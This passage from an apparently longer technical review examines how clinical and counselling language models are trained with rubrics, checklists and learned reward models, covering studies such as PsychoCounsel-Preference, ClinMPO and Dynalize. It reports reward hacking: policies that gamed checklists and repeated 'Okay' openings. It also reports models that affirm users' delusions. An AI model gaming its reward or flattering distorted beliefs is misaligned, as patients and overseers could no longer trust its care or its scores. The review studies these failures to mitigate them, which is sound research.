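If the program counts a question as answered once the model has asked it, the model can rush through the remaining questions in one message. But requiring an actual answer may lead the model to keep pressing a patient who does not want to talk. The program should therefore accept "declined to answer" as a valid entry and show it to the clinician. Patients may also close the window before the checklist is finished, so the most important questions should come early, once the patient has had a chance to explain the problem.

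Deciding which questions to require is harder. In the intake project, each case's checklist reflected a known diagnosis, such as mania caused by a steroid. With a real patient, nobody knows the diagnosis beforehand, so the list has to be general: suicidal thoughts, new medicines, alcohol and drugs, physical illness, and previous episodes of mania. Branching can make it more specific, as in the Columbia screener, where a yes to one question leads to three more. Few patients would finish an interview long enough to cover every rare cause.

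### What the constraints cost

Fixed questions can make a conversation stiff, though experts disagree about how much that matters. In *TRUST*, the model often acknowledged or summarised an answer before moving to the next item. A linguist thought this made the interview smoother and scored the model's communication style 0.20, while a psychologist found it distracting and scored it −0.20. Questioning that feels mechanical in a chat about a bad week may be properly focused in a diagnostic interview. A general chatbot should probably switch to a protocol only when something in the conversation calls for one.

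A filter that decides when to switch will raise false alarms. OpenAI estimated in its October 2025 post that about 0.15% of weekly users, or 15 in 10,000, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a filter catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag about 14 correctly and 100 by mistake, so about one alarm in eight would be correct.

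Whether that is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. Calling an ambulance for 100 people who are not in danger would be harmful and would soon make users hide what they feel. Asking them the first two screening questions takes only a minute per person and is somewhat awkward. More false alarms are therefore acceptable, by a wide margin, from a filter that starts the Columbia screener, with a person reviewing the high-risk results, than from one that blocks the conversation or contacts someone.

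No protocol covers every risk. The questions in the Columbia screener are only about suicide, so a user who is planning to hurt someone, or whose partner is hurting her, can answer no to all of them. A program that stops there would be worse than a clinician with no form, because the clinician would have listened to what the user said before the screening began. A language model also has access to that earlier conversation, and the rules should leave it free to ask about more than the list requires.

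## Reward models learned from experts' preferences

An experienced therapist can often pick the better of two replies more easily than explain why it is better. Learned reward models, the main alternative to written rubric items, rely on that ability. In some clinical projects, however, a language model applying written principles produces the "experts' preferences", so the two approaches differ less than they seem to.

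### How comparisons become a score

Suppose a client writes that failing an exam proves they are useless. Reply A asks what they would tell a friend who had failed, while reply B offers five study tips. A psychologist chooses A. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of someone preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

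$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives A 2.0 and B 1.0, it predicts that psychologists choose A 73% of the time. Training reduces the loss, −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the psychologist's choice. The psychologist chose A, so the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the psychologist had chosen B, the loss would have been −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores about 2.7 times as hard in the opposite direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

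The gap between two scores reflects how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters. If eight psychologists in ten choose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If all ten choose A because of a trivial difference in tone, the fit keeps improving as the gap grows. A split vote on whether to send someone to hospital would produce a smaller gap.

The scores also have no fixed zero, since adding 100 to both replies' scores leaves every prediction unchanged. A 4 on a CTRS item has a written description, but a learned score of 2.0 doesn't show whether a reply is acceptable, only that experts would probably prefer it to one that scores 1.0. This doesn't matter for GRPO, which compares replies to the same prompt, but it makes it hard to set a minimum standard.

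### PsychoCounsel-Preference: principles from experts, labels from GPT-4o

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs’ Psycho-Counseling Skills*, built a large set of comparisons of counselling replies called PsychoCounsel-Preference. Co-authors who are professors of social work and psychiatry helped write seven principles for a good reply. The reply should show empathy, address the client's particular situation, be clear, avoid harmful content, encourage self-exploration, support the client's autonomy, and suit how ready the client is to change.

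The team collected 26,483 client messages, averaging 366 characters. Four language models, drawn from a pool of 20, replied to each message. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle. Two replies became a pair if their average scores differed by at least one point. This gave 34,329 pairs for training and 2,324 for testing.

The team hired two psychotherapists through a freelancing site to check 200 of the pairs. The therapists agreed with each other on 174. One agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 184, and the other on 170. This agreement is good, partly because the team's rule left out close calls. But the therapists checked only this sample, and the preferences in the dataset are GPT-4o's. The dataset is in effect a seven-item rubric whose scores the team converted into pairs.

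The resulting reward models picked the reply GPT-4o preferred in about 98% of the test pairs, compared with 87.3% for the best ready-made reward model the team tried. The therapists matched GPT-4o's labels only 88.5% of the time on average. The test pairs are somewhat easier because each sets the best reply to a message against the worst, but some of the roughly ten-point gap between the reward models and the therapists probably reflects GPT-4o's tendencies rather than clinical judgement.

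Zhang and colleagues next used the reward model to train a policy, Llama3-8B. For each client message, the policy generated eight replies, and the reward model selected the best and the worst. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs without computing advantages, then made the best reply more probable relative to the worst. The share of replies that beat GPT-4o's rose from 29.3% to 87.0%.

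GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded, also judged that contest, using the same seven principles. Any bias towards its own writing would have lowered the win rate, so the larger concern is that the policy had trained on predictions of GPT-4o's marks. Reply length does not explain the gain. When the models had to match the length of GPT-4o's replies, the trained model's win rate fell to 77.0% and the untrained model's to 18.5%, so the gain was about 58 points with or without this constraint.

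The therapists also compared 200 pairs of replies from the trained model and GPT-4o, shown in shuffled order. Their judgments matched GPT-4o's in 82.5% of cases. Without a length limit, they preferred the trained model for empathy 86% of the time and for self-exploration every time, but preferred GPT-4o for clarity 80% of the time. When the replies were matched in length, they preferred the trained model for clarity too. These ratings are the best evidence that the training helped, though they cover single replies, not whole conversations.

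None of the seven principles mentions recognising a serious illness, so the reward model had little chance to learn to favour replies that do so. In one case printed in the paper, a client describes a winter of fearing that people were trying to poison them and that relatives would kill them. Both models respond kindly and ask about other symptoms. Neither suggests a medical assessment, although the client may be developing psychosis. Zhang and colleagues prefer their own model's reply because it acknowledges the client's feelings more fully.

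### ClinMPO: a learned scorer without preferences

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) move further from preferences but still train a reward model in *Evaluating an evidence-guided reinforcement learning framework in aligning light-parameter large language models*. Their method, ClinMPO, begins with 4,474 psychiatry articles. GPT-5 wrote a multiple-choice question from each, with an answer and reasoning, and planted errors in some items. The finished set has 18,569 items, each with a score sheet. Psychiatry experts designed the scoring criteria and reviewed a sample.

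The reward model learned to fill in this score sheet when given a question, the correct answer and a policy's reasoning. It gives −2, 0 or +2 on each of five clinical points: the cause of the illness, symptoms, examinations, alternative diagnoses and treatment. It also adds or subtracts 1 for how clear the language is and 1 for how logical the structure is. The reward is the total, or zero if the total is negative.

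This model is better described as a judge trained to apply a rubric than as a preference model, because nobody chose between two answers and training did not use the Bradley-Terry formula. Its subject matter comes from the papers, but GPT-5 selected what to take from them and which mistakes to insert.

Lin and colleagues raise negative totals to zero so that mostly negative rewards don't stall training. This worry seems misplaced, as it does in TherapyGym, and the policy can no longer learn that a total of −8 is worse than one of −2, because both become zero.

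The eight-billion-parameter ClinMPO policy answered 31.4% of the test questions correctly, compared with 30.8% for the same model trained with ordinary GRPO and 28.3% for the untrained model. A group of 300 medical students also scored 30.8%. ClinMPO's lead of 0.6 points over ordinary GRPO amounts to 11 of the 1,737 questions, which could easily be chance. Its average gain across four model sizes is more convincing, at 2.7 points compared with 1.8 for ordinary GRPO. The similar scores of the model and the students are weak evidence about their relative ability, because Lin and colleagues had selected questions that many language models got wrong.

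### Checklists against ready-made reward models

The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from outside medicine. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports work done partly at Apple on 130,000 requests from ordinary chatbot users. For each request, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was given several answers of varying quality and wrote a weighted list of yes-or-no requirements. Early policies gamed these lists by describing an answer instead of giving one, so the researchers added to every list a requirement that the response directly address the request.

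The same Qwen model scored two answers to each request on every requirement in the checklist, with help from small programs when code could check a requirement. The researchers kept the 40% of answer pairs that differed most on at least one requirement and used them for DPO. This method also produces preferences, but anyone can look up the reason for each one.

For comparison, the researchers used two highly rated reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to choose the better answers, and had the Qwen judge give overall ratings without a checklist. The policy was always Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last three rows of the table are win rates against GPT-4, and the other rows measure how well answers meet stated requirements.

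| Benchmark | Untrained | Checklist | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench, all requirements met | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 |

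The title overstates this result. Checklists were the only method that improved every benchmark, but Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, where it still led by 4.4 points after scores were adjusted for length. Checklists did better on tests of whether an answer meets explicit requirements, which is what a checklist records, while Skywork did better on tests of overall preference. Answering a guideline question is more like the first kind of test, and replying to a grieving client is more like the second.

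Skywork also predicted people's choices much better than the checklist judge on a standard test of reward models, yet it often trained the policy less well. One example suggests why. A model asked to use the word "dense" in a sentence wrote two good ones. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6. Since the researchers trained on the pairs with the largest gaps, a gap like Skywork's could easily teach the policy an arbitrary preference.

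The checklists did worst on pairs that test safety, which is their most worrying result for clinical use. Their scores identified the better answer in 71.4% of these pairs, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. A likely reason is that the checklists come from the user's request, and a dangerous answer may do exactly what the user asked.

### Comparisons in counselling

In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested scorers on cognitive behavioural therapy. They used 118 cases of six sessions each and treated the counsellor's original reply as the good one. Language models wrote the bad replies, each with a subtle fault based on one of 21 complaints that therapy clients have made, such as feeling judged. Three practitioners checked 200 pairs and chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

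The best learned reward model chose correctly in 86.5% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, a general language model instructed to judge. When the original reply was compared with four bad replies instead of one, DeepSeek did better, with 73.4% against the reward model's 67.0%. Zhou and colleagues take the general drop as a sign of poor robustness, but part of it comes from having more replies to beat. A scorer that ranks the original above one bad reply 86.5% of the time would rank it above all four only 56% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

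The two kinds of scorer therefore perform about equally well. The comparison may also test the wrong skill, because the good and bad replies have different authors and a scorer could do well by recognising a style. Retrieved material on therapy raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on pairs from 83.7% to 85.8%, so written knowledge helped a little.

Neither of these comparisons used a validated instrument. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, rubrics beat direct ratings, but those ratings came from a prompted judge rather than a model trained on preferences. Searches of recent preprints found no study that trains one policy on a validated instrument and another on experts' preferences for the same task, though one may exist. Huang and colleagues were well placed to run such a study, since their practitioners could have chosen the better of two therapy sessions as well as rating each on the CTRS. The two policies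 would need to be compared on a third measure, preferably patients' outcomes, because either score would favour the policy trained on it.

### What each kind of score picks up

Preferences can reflect qualities that are hard to describe in an instrument's items, such as good timing or kindness that doesn't sound rehearsed. A psychologist who reacts to these qualities will choose responses that have them, and the reward model may learn to recognise them. It will also learn whatever else influenced the choice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people label under time pressure, that reasonable labellers disagree, and that they may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Labellers can similarly prefer a response because it agrees with the client.

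Training amplifies a slight bias in the experts' choices. Suppose psychologists choose the longer of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward model then scores the longer reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In a GRPO group of equally good replies, the longer ones always get the positive advantages, even though the psychologists preferred the shorter reply 40% of the time.

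Written criteria are easier to inspect and edit than a learned reward model. A clinician who thinks the rubric line "praises the client's courage" encourages flattery can simply delete it, but a reward model has no such line to remove. However, a policy can exploit gaps in a rubric as readily as biases in a learned score.

### When the learned score rises and the counselling gets worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when a learned score is optimized too far. Later researchers look for the same sign of this problem, a learned score that keeps rising while an outside measure of quality falls. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues found it in counselling, using a reward model that learned from clinicians, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026).

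The team at Sword Health, a digital health company, had about 30,000 training samples with preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. Their Bradley-Terry model predicted 78.5% of held-out preferences. They used it to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 updates, with and without a correction called Dynalize, and measured quality on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations.

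| Reward | Learned score, late in training | MindEval, best point | MindEval, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Reward model with Dynalize | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |

With the reward model alone, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Many replies also ended by offering the client two options. Of MindEval's ratings, the one for natural, unformulaic communication fell the most, from 3.29 at the best point to 2.52 late in training.

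A psychologist might reasonably choose a reply that begins with "Okay", but the same opening would be tiresome in every conversation. Comparing two replies doesn't capture this problem, so Baldo and colleagues tried training on up to four consecutive replies so that the reward model could detect the repetition. MindEval scores still rose and then fell.

Dynalize adds written criteria during training. Every five updates, another language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores, looks for a pattern that the reward model seems to favour, and may write a penalty for it. A judge checks each reply against the current list:

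$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5\sum_j h_j$$

Here r_RM is the learned score, and hⱼ is 1 if the reply shows fault j. If the listed faults include opening with "Okay" and asking several questions at once, a reply that does both loses a full point. A score of 1.4 would then fall to 0.4, below that of a plainer reply that scores 0.9. The process drops a penalty once no sampled reply triggers it.

The language model that wrote the penalties also graded MindEval, which would be a serious flaw if it were the only grader. When Kimi-K3 graded instead, the final gap was slightly larger, at 4.06 against 3.54. But some of the same researchers developed MindEval, and clinicians' ratings of the trained models would be stronger evidence.

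The most useful result may come from their attempt to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the better reply avoided the known faults, then retrained the model. Its accuracy on held-out preferences rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained on the new version again got worse on MindEval, mostly because of different faults. Correcting a learned score with more examples is evidently much harder than removing a criterion.

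### Whether clinicians would trust the preferences

These experiments treat the labellers' choices as the standard, but the choices may be clinically unsound. In *When AI Colludes*, a 2026 Viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*, the psychiatrist Tahseen calls this problem "collusion", a term borrowed from clinical practice. A clinician colludes by accepting a patient's unreliable account without checking it against observation, other people's reports or the known course of the illness. This is an error even when the patient is sincere.

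According to Tahseen, an AI system risks something similar when nobody has assessed whether its input is reliable, training rewards agreement with that input, and nothing corroborates it. All three conditions are common when developers train on users' or labellers' preferences. A person with a persecutory delusion may give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes the supposed plot seriously. Tahseen cites a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude in which exchanges with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices received positive feedback more often than usual. Tahseen notes that the ratings are not representative and that the study could not confirm that anyone's beliefs had become distorted.

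Tahseen proposes that clinicians write a scheme for labelling preferences, which would specify when a reply that gently challenges an account should beat one that affirms it. Developers would report how well labellers agree and compare models before and after the scheme is used. Tahseen acknowledges that the article doesn't test this proposal. The argument is persuasive about users' thumbs-up ratings. It is less clear how much clinicians could add when they label a short written message, because they can't telephone a relative or consult a history. A written standard doesn't guarantee agreement either. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly even when they rated models' replies on a shared rubric.

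### Combining preferences with written criteria

A labelling scheme like Tahseen's would combine written principles with preferences, using the principles to guide the choice between answers. Several recent projects combine the two in other ways. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses preferences to train a model to write rubrics for emotional support. The model reads a conversation and produces weighted criteria, and its reward is higher when those criteria favour the reply that people preferred. A rubric could favour that reply for a bad reason, such as its length, so the researchers also reward the model for giving the most weight to the kind of support that the preferred reply uses most.

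*ConRub-Med* (2026) starts with medical rubrics and adds comparisons when the rubric can no longer separate the answers. The share of GRPO groups with tied rewards rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the training data to 7.7% in the third, usually because every answer had full marks. A judge then compared tied answers in pairs, which produced a training signal for 90 of 847 tied groups. The average on medical tests hardly changed (51.5 to 51.8), but a separate average for generalisation rose from 63.0 to 74.3. Such a large gain from 90 groups is surprising and needs to be replicated.

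Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, attach each preference to a criterion. In the feverish baby example, the reply that recommends hospital and ibuprofen is better on urgency than the one that only asks about feeding, but worse on drug safety, which a single overall label would hide. Their reward model learns a separate comparison for each criterion c:

$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A \mid c) - r(B \mid c))}}$$

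Gemini 3 Pro wrote the criteria, while medical professionals corrected batches of 500 that then served as examples for the next round. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers and agreed with experts 93.2% of the time. To train a policy, Geng and colleagues combine the criteria as

$$R = \text{clip}(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\; 0,\; 1+\beta) - \lambda S_3$$

S₁ is the score for clinical accuracy and completeness, with a maximum of 1, S₂ counts extras such as empathy, and S₃ counts safety violations. λ is set to at least 1 + β so that the penalty acts as a veto. With β = 0.2 and λ = 1.5, a flawless reply with one dangerous recommendation scores 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, below the 0 for a harmless but useless reply. At λ = 1.2, the lowest permitted value, the two replies would tie, so λ should be strictly greater than 1 + β.

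Training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model this way raised its overall accuracy by 22.3% and its safety compliance by 21.7% on the team's own benchmark. These gains are relative to the untrained model, so they don't show how much the separate criteria contributed. Licensed physicians labelled all 795 cases in the benchmark and agreed closely (weighted kappa 0.88). But only 230 of its 5,505 criterion-level comparisons concern safety, and the safety judgements need more testing than the rest because a single false alarm can heavily penalize the best answer in a group.
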